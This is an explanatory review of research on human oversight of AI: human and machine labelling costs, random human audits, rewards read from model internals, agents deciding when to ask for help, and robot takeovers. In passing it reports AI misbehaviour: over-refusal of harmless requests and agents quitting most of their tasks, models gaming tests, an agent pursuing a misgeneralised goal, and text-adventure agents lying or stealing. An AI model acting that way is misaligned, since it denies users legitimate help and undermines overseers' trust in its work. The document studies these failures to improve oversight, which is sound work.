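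| | Constitutional AI | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels replaced | Comparisons about harm | About 27,000 ratings of answers to safety-related prompts |
| Human labels kept | 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness | All comparisons about helpfulness, plus 518 answers labelled by researchers |
| Other human work | Principles and many of the prompts | Detailed policy, statements and grader instructions |

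Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on human safety labels. Researchers who did not know which model had written each answer judged the results.

| Training | Answers with disallowed content | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| With human safety labels | 0% | 15.3% |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The rule-trained model does better than the model trained on human labels on the paper's summary score, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. But it would be the worse choice if disallowed content could cause a catastrophe. On unsafe prompts from real users, three automated checks found disallowed content in 4% to 5% of its answers, compared with 0.2% to 1.2% for the model trained on human labels.

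The excessive refusals may have come from gaps in the data rather than bad human judgement. The first model trained on the human labels refused every harmless request in the test, because the data contained too few examples in which a needless refusal ranked low. Mu and colleagues had to repair the data before running the comparison above. With rules, developers can generate the missing examples.

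The rules removed the need for nearly all human safety ratings, but those ratings had made up only about 1% of the comparison data. People still supplied the other 99%, which was about helpfulness.

### What labels cost and how good they are

A more recent approach uses a small number of human labels to guide a much larger number of machine labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million public comparisons of mixed quality and selected 26 million to train Skywork AI's reward models. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on comparisons that people had checked, then looked for unchecked comparisons similar to the ones it got wrong. Several language models labelled these after reading up to eight similar human-labelled examples. Reward models and language models then curated tens of millions more comparisons without human help.

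People took between ten seconds and five minutes to check each pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. They fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, less than 2% of the final collection of 26 million. The true number may be much lower, since the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. At 3,000 a week, checking the whole collection would have taken 167 years.

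Liu and colleagues also relabelled their human-verified pairs in four ways and measured how often each way reproduced the original label.

| Who labelled the pair | Agreement on objective questions | Agreement on subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

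The original labels came from people who could consult search engines and language models, which may favour the mixed methods. But another experiment also suggests that human input mattered. The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points when people filtered a batch of training data, but by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models filtered it alone. Liu and colleagues could not afford to test the strongest reasoning models of the time on the full collection, so newer labelling models may do better alone.

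Machine labels did very well on a narrower task. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026) trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, about 8 cents each. The language model GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. The researchers fine-tuned four small language models on each set of labels and tested them against the majority vote of several people. The table gives F1 scores for two of the four models, averaged over hostile and other comments.

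| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

The large machine-labelled set produced the better classifier in three of four cases, at about a tenth of the cost. However, each human training label came from a single crowdworker, so the classifiers trained on human labels learned from individual mistakes that a majority vote would have removed. Paying three people per comment would have made the labels more accurate but tripled their cost.

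The wording of the question also mattered. Hakimi and colleagues first asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. With 3,800 labels, splitting the question this way gave better classifiers than asking a single general question. The split was first introduced to help human labellers, who agreed very little when they had to answer everything at once. Mu and colleagues broke their policy into small statements for much the same reason.

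### Why people should check at random

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model gives harmful answers. A second model labels 10,000 answers and marks 30% as harmful. People then label a random sample of 500 of those 10,000 answers. In that sample, the second model marked 32% as harmful, but people marked only 24%. The second model overstates the rate by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 22%. The human labels alone would have given a higher estimate, 24%, because the sample happened to include a slightly larger share of answers that the second model marks as harmful than the full set did.

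Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, give the general form of this correction. Each answer counts as

g + (S/π)(Y − g),

where g is the machine's label, Y is the human label, π is the probability that a person checks this answer, and S is 1 if someone does and 0 otherwise. With 500 checks among 10,000 answers, π is 0.05, so every mistake that people find counts 20 times, standing in for the mistakes they had no time to find. S/π averages 1 over repeated random draws. The two g terms then cancel and leave Y, however biased the machine is.

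People can check some kinds of answer more often than others, as long as they know each answer's probability of being checked and none is zero. Checking only low-confidence answers breaks this condition, and it can miss the worst mistakes because reviewers never see the errors a model makes with high confidence. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence. The share was 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on labels from GPT-5.2, and 21% to 39% for those trained on labels from Qwen3.5, another language model.

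Correcting machine labels with a few hundred human labels introduces random error. Wang and Li tested three language models on three collections of text, using estimates that combined the models' probabilities with a sample of human labels. In all nine cases, these estimates were more accurate than estimates from the same number of human labels alone. But on one collection, of reports about protests, the uncorrected machine labels were even more accurate. Developers need some human labels to find out whether the same is true of their own data.

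It is also a mistake to keep checking until the result looks good, because the usual margins of error assume that the number of checks was fixed beforehand. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method whose guarantees hold no matter when the checking stops. The method also uses the model's judgements to choose the human checks that would be most informative. *Metric Match* (2026) similarly uses several models' labels to choose texts for human labelling, instead of choosing them purely at random.

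### Dividing a fixed budget

How much should go to people if both kinds of label cost money? For estimating an average, a simple calculation gives a useful answer. If people check n items and the machine labels a separate, larger set of N, the variance of the corrected estimate is

a²/n + b²/N,

where a is the standard deviation of the difference between human and machine labels, and b is that of the machine labels themselves. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

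n/N = (a/b)·√(machine price / human price).

In the TikTok study, a human label cost about 77 times as much as a machine label. If a is half of b, the best plan is to buy one human label for every 17 or 18 machine labels, which puts about four-fifths of the money into human labels. A more accurate machine reduces a, and so reduces the share of the money that should go to human labels.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study a related choice in which machine labels are free and human judgement comes at two prices. Their example is a moderator who has two AI risk assessments of the same post. The moderator can quickly say which assessment seems closer to the truth, or can investigate the post fully at ρ times the cost. The budget B must satisfy

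ρ × (full investigations) + (quick comparisons) ≤ B.

With a budget of 1,000 and ρ = 10, the moderator could do 60 investigations and 400 comparisons. Dong and colleagues prove that without some full investigations, the estimate does not converge on the truth, however many comparisons the moderator makes. Comparisons are worth making only if they provide enough information for the share of the budget they use. The method first uses a small set of fully investigated cases to determine which treatment suits each post. It then assigns the treatments at random, with probabilities that depend on the post.

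Budgeting for training data requires a different calculation because the aim is a good reward model rather than an accurate average. Liu and colleagues suggest pricing human labels at $0.50 each, machine labels guided by human examples at $0.05 and fully automatic labels at $0.01. Their $50,000 example goes over budget because it spends the full amount on the first two types and then adds several million automatic labels. The same $50,000 could instead buy 50,000 human labels ($25,000), 200,000 guided labels ($10,000) and 1.5 million automatic ones ($15,000).

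None of these plans works well for rare disasters. At $0.50 per random check, under the 3/n rule, it costs $1,500 to support a claim that the error rate is at most one in 1,000, and $1.5 million for one in a million, even if people find no mistakes.

### Rewards from inside the model

A labelling model has to read and judge every answer, which is expensive if it also has to search the web for facts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to read the judgement directly from a model's internal activity. A feature is a pattern of this activity that corresponds to a concept, such as whether a claim is true, and a probe is a small classifier that detects the pattern.

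One study aimed to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out factual claims in answers written by the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and checked them with web searches. Probes then learned to predict the results of these checks from Gemma's internal activity. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and this score served as the reward for reinforcement learning. These probes took their input from a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training could not raise its score by changing its internal activity.

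Each reward cost about a ninetieth as much as a judgement from Gemini would have. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, partly by monitoring the answers and choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections. Only 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The same monitoring reduced the original model's hallucinations by about 31%, so roughly half the benefit needed no reinforcement learning.

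Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe has less capacity than a large reward model to learn a wrong rule that happens to fit the data. But it can still learn the labeller's mistakes. The labels here came from Gemini, so if Gemini accepted a false claim, the probes would have learned to accept similar ones.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks an ordinary program can replace the judge. It compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests. People write the problems and tests once, and the program can then check any number of attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, credits rewards from such checks with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding.

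The method doesn't extend to tasks where several different answers could be right, or where quality depends on context or long-term consequences. A program can check whether code runs but not whether a reply to someone in distress was kind. Even for code, the reward depends only on what the tests measure, so a model can learn to game the tests, as in the experiments by Beigi and colleagues.

In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe language-model judges and lists of written criteria as ways to extend automatic rewards to tasks without exact answers. Some developers go further and reward a model for being confident or for giving the same answer several times, though a model can do both when its answer is false. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit, and more prone to correlated errors, as it relies less on independent evidence.

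### When the labeller and the learner share a blind spot

A second labelling model, like another reward model in an ensemble, adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Language models learn from similar text, and the paper on anytime-valid inference notes that their errors are often highly correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that a large panel of language models acting as judges may be worth only a few independent votes.

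The problem is worse when the model in training resembles its labeller. Training removes the harmful behaviour that the labeller detects and leaves the rest, or even rewards it. A test that uses the same labeller will still show excellent results. Mu and colleagues used their own grader for part of their evaluation and acknowledged this risk, so they added human judges and other automated checks.

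In the TikTok study, Hakimi and colleagues tried two language models, each with two set-ups. All four combinations marked comments about border control as hostile at rates 45 to 63 percentage points higher than people did. Their agreement would have made the labels look correct. Too few comments were about border control to affect the overall score noticeably, so the bias did not show in the good average accuracy.

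Human labels are also flawed. The crowdworkers in that study agreed with one another only moderately (0.43 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. People can share a bias as easily as models can, particularly if they all follow the same poor instructions. They also don't reliably catch what a machine misses, as Anthropic's permission experiment showed.

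The objection therefore shows that average accuracy is not enough to judge an overseer by, because a second opinion is useful only where the first one is wrong. It doesn't show that human labels are always better. Human checks are most likely to catch those errors when the people doing them have time, clear criteria and a way to look things up. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The same people improved it by 3.2 points when they had guidelines for each pair and access to search engines and other tools.

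## How often must an agent ask for help?

An agent that decides when to ask for help could take up less of people's time than one they have to watch. It acts alone in familiar situations and sends a query (a request for a human judgement or action) in unfamiliar ones. The number of queries it needs depends on whether it can recover from its mistakes.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Most learning theory assumes that an agent can make up for any mistake later. The usual goal is for the average error per step to shrink towards zero. An agent that has made 10 mistakes by step 100, 100 by step 10,000 and 1,000 by step one million meets this goal, because its error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. But its total number of mistakes keeps rising, and one of them may be irreversible.

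An agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps, because the chances multiply (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To raise that 37% to 99%, the agent must keep its average risk to about one in a million per step.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that meets a situation x at each step and either acts or asks a mentor. The mentor has a fixed policy m and, when asked, shows the agent the action m(x). Each action a has a probability μ(x, a) of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided none has happened before. The product of these probabilities over all T steps is the agent's overall chance of staying safe, and its shortfall is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never sees the probabilities, since in real life people see only whether a disaster happened.

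The aim is for both the shortfall and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the length of the run, T, grows. A longer run can be safer in total because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful from the start.

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one:

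|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in situation x′, the risk increases by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, asking rarely is not safe in general. In the worst case, if the fraction of the time that an agent asks for help falls to zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

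Their proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its borders. The safe action can differ from one section to the next, so an answer in one section gives the agent no information about any other.

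Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. It guesses wrong half the time, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11 over a million steps, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly e⁻¹¹, or less than one in 50,000.

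The number of sections must be larger than the number of queries, because otherwise the agent could ask once in each section. It must also be smaller than the number of steps, because with as many sections as steps, local generalization would make each wrong guess almost harmless.

### When an agent can learn to stop asking

The agent fails in that example because the mentor's policy consists of 10,000 unrelated facts. The positive theorem requires the policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, a robot might decide whether to cross a wet ramp using a rule of the form "cross if the slipperiness is below c". The class of these rules has VC dimension 1, because c can be chosen to give either answer for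 one ramp, but no value of c makes the robot cross the more slippery of two ramps and wait at the other.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm brings both the shortfall and the share of queries toward zero as T grows, provided the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity, the same holds for any situations, even ones an adversary picks.

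The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies with a weight for each. At occasional random steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that gave the wrong answer. On other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights and checks which action it would take. It then searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the algorithm asks the mentor for help.

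Suppose the mentor crosses the ramp only when its slipperiness is 0.60 or less, and the robot doesn't know this limit. The robot has stored one crossing, at 0.20, and asks for help when the ramp's slipperiness is more than 0.10 away from that of the nearest stored crossing. In this invented run, the robot's chosen policy proposes crossing every time.

| Slipperiness | Nearest stored crossing | Distance | What happens |
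|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | The robot crosses, as the mentor would |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | The robot asks; the mentor crosses, and the robot stores this |
| 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 | The robot crosses, but the mentor would have waited |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | The robot asks; the mentor waits |

The robot makes a mistake in the third row, but if L is 0.1, this adds at most 0.1 × 0.07, or 0.7%, to the risk. The weights keep the number of such mistakes low, and the distance rule keeps the risk from each one small. The total added risk is therefore at most about L × (distance limit) × (number of mistakes). With L at 0.1, a distance limit of 0.01 and 20 mistakes, that comes to 2%.

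A tighter limit requires more questions. With one measurement, about 100 stored answers per action cover the range from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.01. With six measurements, the same spacing requires about 100⁶, or a trillion, stored answers per action.

### Earning a reward as well

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that must also earn reward in a world without resets. In one example, an agent chooses between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent cannot tell which is which, so it cannot safely ignore an untried action or try it.

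They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier definitions compare the agent with the ideal policy only from the agent's current state, so an agent that has ruined everything counts as doing as well as possible because no policy could do better from there.

The proof has three stages. The first takes an ordinary learner, which sees the right answer after every step, and turns it into one that sees answers only when it asks. The second adds the distance rule, which turns this learner into an agent that avoids catastrophe. The third leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that the loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the shortfall in safety. If the agent rarely takes a much riskier action than the mentor would, it ends up in similar situations and so earns similar reward. The average loss per step therefore goes to zero.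 The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor.

If n measurements describe a situation, the share of T steps on which the agent asks for help falls roughly as T to the power −1/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, an agent with one measurement asks on about 3% of a million steps, and halving that share takes 16 times as many steps. With ten measurements, it asks on about 53%, and halving the share takes about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the saving is very small when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because their agent starts with no knowledge. They expect that an initial set of examples could considerably reduce the number of requests, which would help agents built on language models.

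### What the theorems take for granted

These theorems assume a mentor who always answers and always follows the same policy. Real people tire, as the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment seemed to, and then their answers depend on how many questions they have already been asked, so the agent no longer has a fixed policy to learn. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can satisfy the theorem and still cause a catastrophe.

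Several agents may also need the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a group of agents that are each missing one piece of information. In every period, an agent can search existing records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the one person they share. A successful search saves that person an interruption and leaves them more attention for the other agents, so the best time to ask depends on the whole queue. Giving an agent more independent work can make it ask sooner and increase the demand on the person, probably because the agent then loses less by waiting for an answer.

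The measure of similarity may be the hardest requirement to meet. At the top of a staircase, one centimetre separates a safe position from a fall. If the robot measures similarity by distance along the floor, local generalization holds only with an enormous L, and the guarantee becomes useless unless the distance limit is well below a centimetre. Plaut and colleagues discuss X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which usually carry a similar cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the situation would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only the exact distances, not the description itself, but recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

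The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy. This requirement is reasonable for a ramp, where a person can guess the form of the rule, but nobody can write down a comparable class for everything a user might want from an office assistant.

### Asking when in doubt

Practical systems often use the agent's own uncertainty instead of distance. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) measured this by running an agent's neural network 100 times on each situation, with a random fifth of its units switched off each time. The uncertainty score combines how much the runs disagree with how undecided each run is. For example, the score is 0.69 if half the runs are certain of "left" and half are certain of "right", and also if every run rates the two as equally good. When the score passed a threshold, a language model chose the action instead.

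The agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and it asked a language model for advice when its uncertainty exceeded a threshold. On maps of the size it had trained on, the advice did not consistently help, and on the largest maps a 3-billion-parameter model reduced the average reward from 0.79 to 0.71. On transfer tasks, the agent and the model together reached 0.95. The best threshold depended heavily on the model. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave such unreliable advice that the agent did best with a threshold above 0.9. With a 72-billion-parameter model on one map size, the best threshold was 0.12, so the agent asked at nearly every step. The threshold therefore has to reflect the quality of the advice as well as the agent's uncertainty.

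In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the agent makes this comparison explicitly. It keeps updating its estimate of the probability that it will succeed, and hands the task to a stronger model when that has the higher expected value. In the simplest case, if success has value V, handing over has cost c and the stronger model succeeds with probability q, the agent should hand over when its own probability of success is below q − c/V. With q = 0.95, V = 100 and c = 10, the threshold is 85%, so an agent that succeeds 60% of the time but estimates 90% will never ask. The paper proves that the method's losses depend on how accurate these estimates are, and in its simulations the method fails when they are poor.

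Language-model agents usually have no numerical threshold for deciding when to ask for help, and they often decide badly. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removed necessary information from programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about it. With complete information, the models solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts, but they solved only 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask. Training that rewarded good questions improved a 32-billion-parameter model. In the 156 scenarios of *DelegationBench* (2026), every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out the task than when judging a proposed action. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor way to predict how often it will consult its user.

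### When the agent is sure and wrong

Even a well-chosen threshold fails if the agent is confident in its mistake. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running right, often jumping over the coin.

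The researchers then let the agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained on the new levels. They tried five rules based on the first agent's action probabilities, such as asking when its most likely action had a low probability. With each rule, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, but fewer than when it asked equally often at random. The agent rarely asked at the coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin and the level had failed to end.

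An anomaly detector that looked for unusual screens was only slightly better than these rules, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. A detector that used the agent's internal activity did about as well as asking for help at random.

To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The program given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program given only the agent's internal activity asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and seemed to be responding to ledges. The agent had probably never learned to represent the coin, because running right was enough to earn the reward in training.

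This is a problem for any rule based on the agent's own doubt. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a fatal action is safe, and less sure than that in half of all harmless situations. A doubt threshold low enough to make it ask before the fatal action also makes it ask in all those harmless situations. If the agent is completely sure that the fatal action is safe, only a rule of asking every time will prevent it.

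Random queries can still reveal mistakes an agent is confident about, just as random checks reveal them in machine labels. But an agent that asks at random on 10% of steps catches only 10% of these mistakes, far too few to prevent a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm asks both at random and when a situation is unfamiliar.

### Training the agent and the overseer together

Agents can also learn from consequences when to ask for help. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) keeps an existing agent's policy fixed and adds a choice at every step between acting and asking. As the agent makes this choice, a human overseer simultaneously decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The overseer can change the action only if the agent asks and the overseer chooses to oversee, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

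Both players receive the same reward. In the paper's grid world, an unsafe action reduced the reward by 50 points, while asking and overseeing each reduced it by 0.1. If we ignore effects on later steps, asking and overseeing together are worthwhile when they have more than a 0.4% chance (0.2/50) of preventing a violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, the human never loses when the agent gains by acting instead of asking. This is true by definition when the human and the agent have identical rewards. In practice, it is hard to set a reward that reflects what the human cares about.

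Lava was added to the grid world after the agent had learned its route. The overseer knew only how to avoid immediate danger and replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. As the agent and overseer practiced, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. They learned where the danger was by running into it, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

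In a second experiment, two language models with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked for help at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. The model in the human's role oversaw the agent at 99.8% of risky points.

If the two models' lapses are independent, about 0.8% of risky decisions still go ahead without oversight. Over 100 risky decisions, the chance that at least one goes ahead without oversight is about 55%. A model that always answers and never gets bored is much closer to the ideal mentor than a person is.

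### Adjusting caution to a target

If nobody knows the right level of caution in advance, the agent can adjust it as results come in. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give each possible action a usefulness score U. Several overseers, which can be small language models, also score the action and compare it with a safe default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty Δ is the sum of the differences between their scores for the action and for the default. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

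U − λΔ,

where λ is the level of caution. After each step the program changes λ by η × (loss − α), where α is the violation rate that people are prepared to accept, the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the changes. With α = 10% and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a safe step lowers it by 0.01. Nine safe steps therefore cancel out one violation, which is what keeps the rate near one in ten.

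Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. A language model identified the violations, and only avoidable ones counted. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
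| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No constraint | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even if an adversary chooses them, as long as the agent learns about each violation and always chooses the safe default once it is cautious enough. But it limits only the long-run rate of violations. In T steps there can be up to αT violations plus (λ* − λ₀)/η + 1 more, where λ₀ is the initial caution and λ* is the level at which the agent always chooses the default. If λ* is 0.8, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the bound allows nine extra violations, however small α is.

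Starting with maximum caution removes most of the extra violations, but λ then falls slightly after each safe step until something goes wrong. The method finds the limit of safe behaviour by sometimes crossing it, so it suits harms that people can tolerate at some rate. Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

### Quitting instead of asking

An agent with nobody to ask can stop instead. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

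Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed it, and the third required it when the agent could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. In the Bitcoin example, the agent that was allowed to quit noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money to the first address. Requiring agents to quit raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. These effects differed greatly between models.

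| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, quitting required | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

An agent that abandons 72% of its tasks is probably less helpful, even if its helpfulness score does not drop. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) offers a likely explanation for such a score. The benchmark's original helpfulness score largely measures whether the agent completed the task safely, so an agent loses little by quitting a task that it would have completed unsafely. When Plaut removed safety from the helpfulness score, models that became safer through training also became less helpful. Quitting also leaves the user to answer the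 question or do the task.

Stopping isn't always safe either. One of the benchmark's tasks is to send firefighters to a burning building, and Plaut points out that refusing could be among the most dangerous responses.

All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Training four of them for safety made them much more careful, and 84% of the improvement survived later training for helpfulness. But none of the training produced models that were both very safe and very helpful. The training data did contain a simple strategy that usually scored well on both, which was to look up the missing facts and then offer the user clear options before acting.

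## How far have robots reduced the need for human intervention?

A person supervising a physical robot can answer its questions, but can also take the controls, steer the robot out of trouble and hand control back. Roboticists call this a takeover, and they use recordings of takeovers to train the robot.

Takeovers can give a robot examples that demonstrations lack. Someone who shows a robot how to thread a ring over a peg will rarely jam the ring, so the recording usually contains no example of freeing it. A robot that imitates the recording will sooner or later jam the ring and have no example to follow. If a person takes over at that point, the robot gets an example of how to free the ring.

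The simplest methods add the person's corrective movements to the demonstrations and retrain the policy to copy them all. HIL-SERL, a 2025 method that several later systems build on, uses reinforcement learning instead. It stores the corrections with the robot's own attempts and trains the policy to earn a reward for completing the task. With either approach, someone normally has to watch the robot throughout to know when to take over.

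### Handing over within a budget

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot decide when to hand control to its supervisor, so that the supervisor can do other work. It hands over when the situation is novel or success looks unlikely.

The method measures novelty by training several copies of the policy on different samples of the human data and comparing the actions they propose. If the copies disagree strongly, the situation is probably unlike anything in the data. A separate network estimates the robot's chance of completing the task, giving more weight to early success than to late success. This estimate identifies familiar but difficult situations, such as bringing a fork close to someone's mouth.

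The supervisor sets a target rate of handovers, for example 1% of steps. The program then sets one threshold for novelty and another for risk, each at a level that only 1% of the states visited so far have exceeded, so the total rate can approach 2%. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty triggered handovers on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The supervisor keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the supervisor's own and the risk is below its median level, which makes takeovers less frequent but longer.

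| Who decides when to hand over | Takeovers per successful episode | Human-controlled steps per successful episode | Successes without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person (HG-DAgger) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
| The robot (ThriftyDAgger) | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger, which lets the robot choose when to hand over control, learned more than HG-DAgger, but its supervisor had to steer for about twice as many steps. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as the time lost in switching plus the time spent steering. If each switch takes L steps, the burden is 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. These are equal when L is about 38, so ThriftyDAgger reduces the burden only if a switch takes longer than that. But the formula leaves out the time that HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching the robot.

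Watching becomes a serious burden when one person supervises several robots. In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and, when the robots could request help, played a memory card game between requests. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session and the players found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs with the next best method that let robots request help. The robots also completed 5.1 tasks when people had to watch all three and decide for themselves when to intervene, but the supervisors did nothing else.

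With a person on call, the trained policy succeeded in all 20 simulated trials and in all 15 trials on a physical robot that routed a cable around pegs. These samples are too small to rule out a substantial failure rate.

### Recovering from a stall without a person

Deng, Gao and colleagues argue in *UniIntervene* (June 2026) that most of the human effort in training robots goes into helping robots that have stopped making progress, rather than into preventing harm. Their program does most of this work in place of a person.

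The program needs a measure of progress, so the researchers trained a network on recorded successes and failures to estimate a value V between 0 and 1. In a successful recording, V should rise evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at completion, and in a failed one it should stay at 0. When the robot proposes an action, another network predicts the result one step ahead and estimates that result's value.

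A low V is not enough reason to step in, because a robot often passes through poor positions while it adjusts its grip. The program therefore uses the recent trend:

R = (1 − V) × Σ (ε − ΔV),

where ΔV is the change in V at each step, ε is the expected gain per step, and the sum covers a window of recent steps, with older ones counting for less. Suppose ε is 0.02, the window is ten steps long and all steps count equally. A robot stuck at V = 0.3 has R = 0.7 × 10 × 0.02, or 0.14. A robot that gains 0.02 per step has R = 0. One that is stuck at 0.9 has R = 0.02, because it has nearly finished. The program steps in when its estimate of R passes a threshold.

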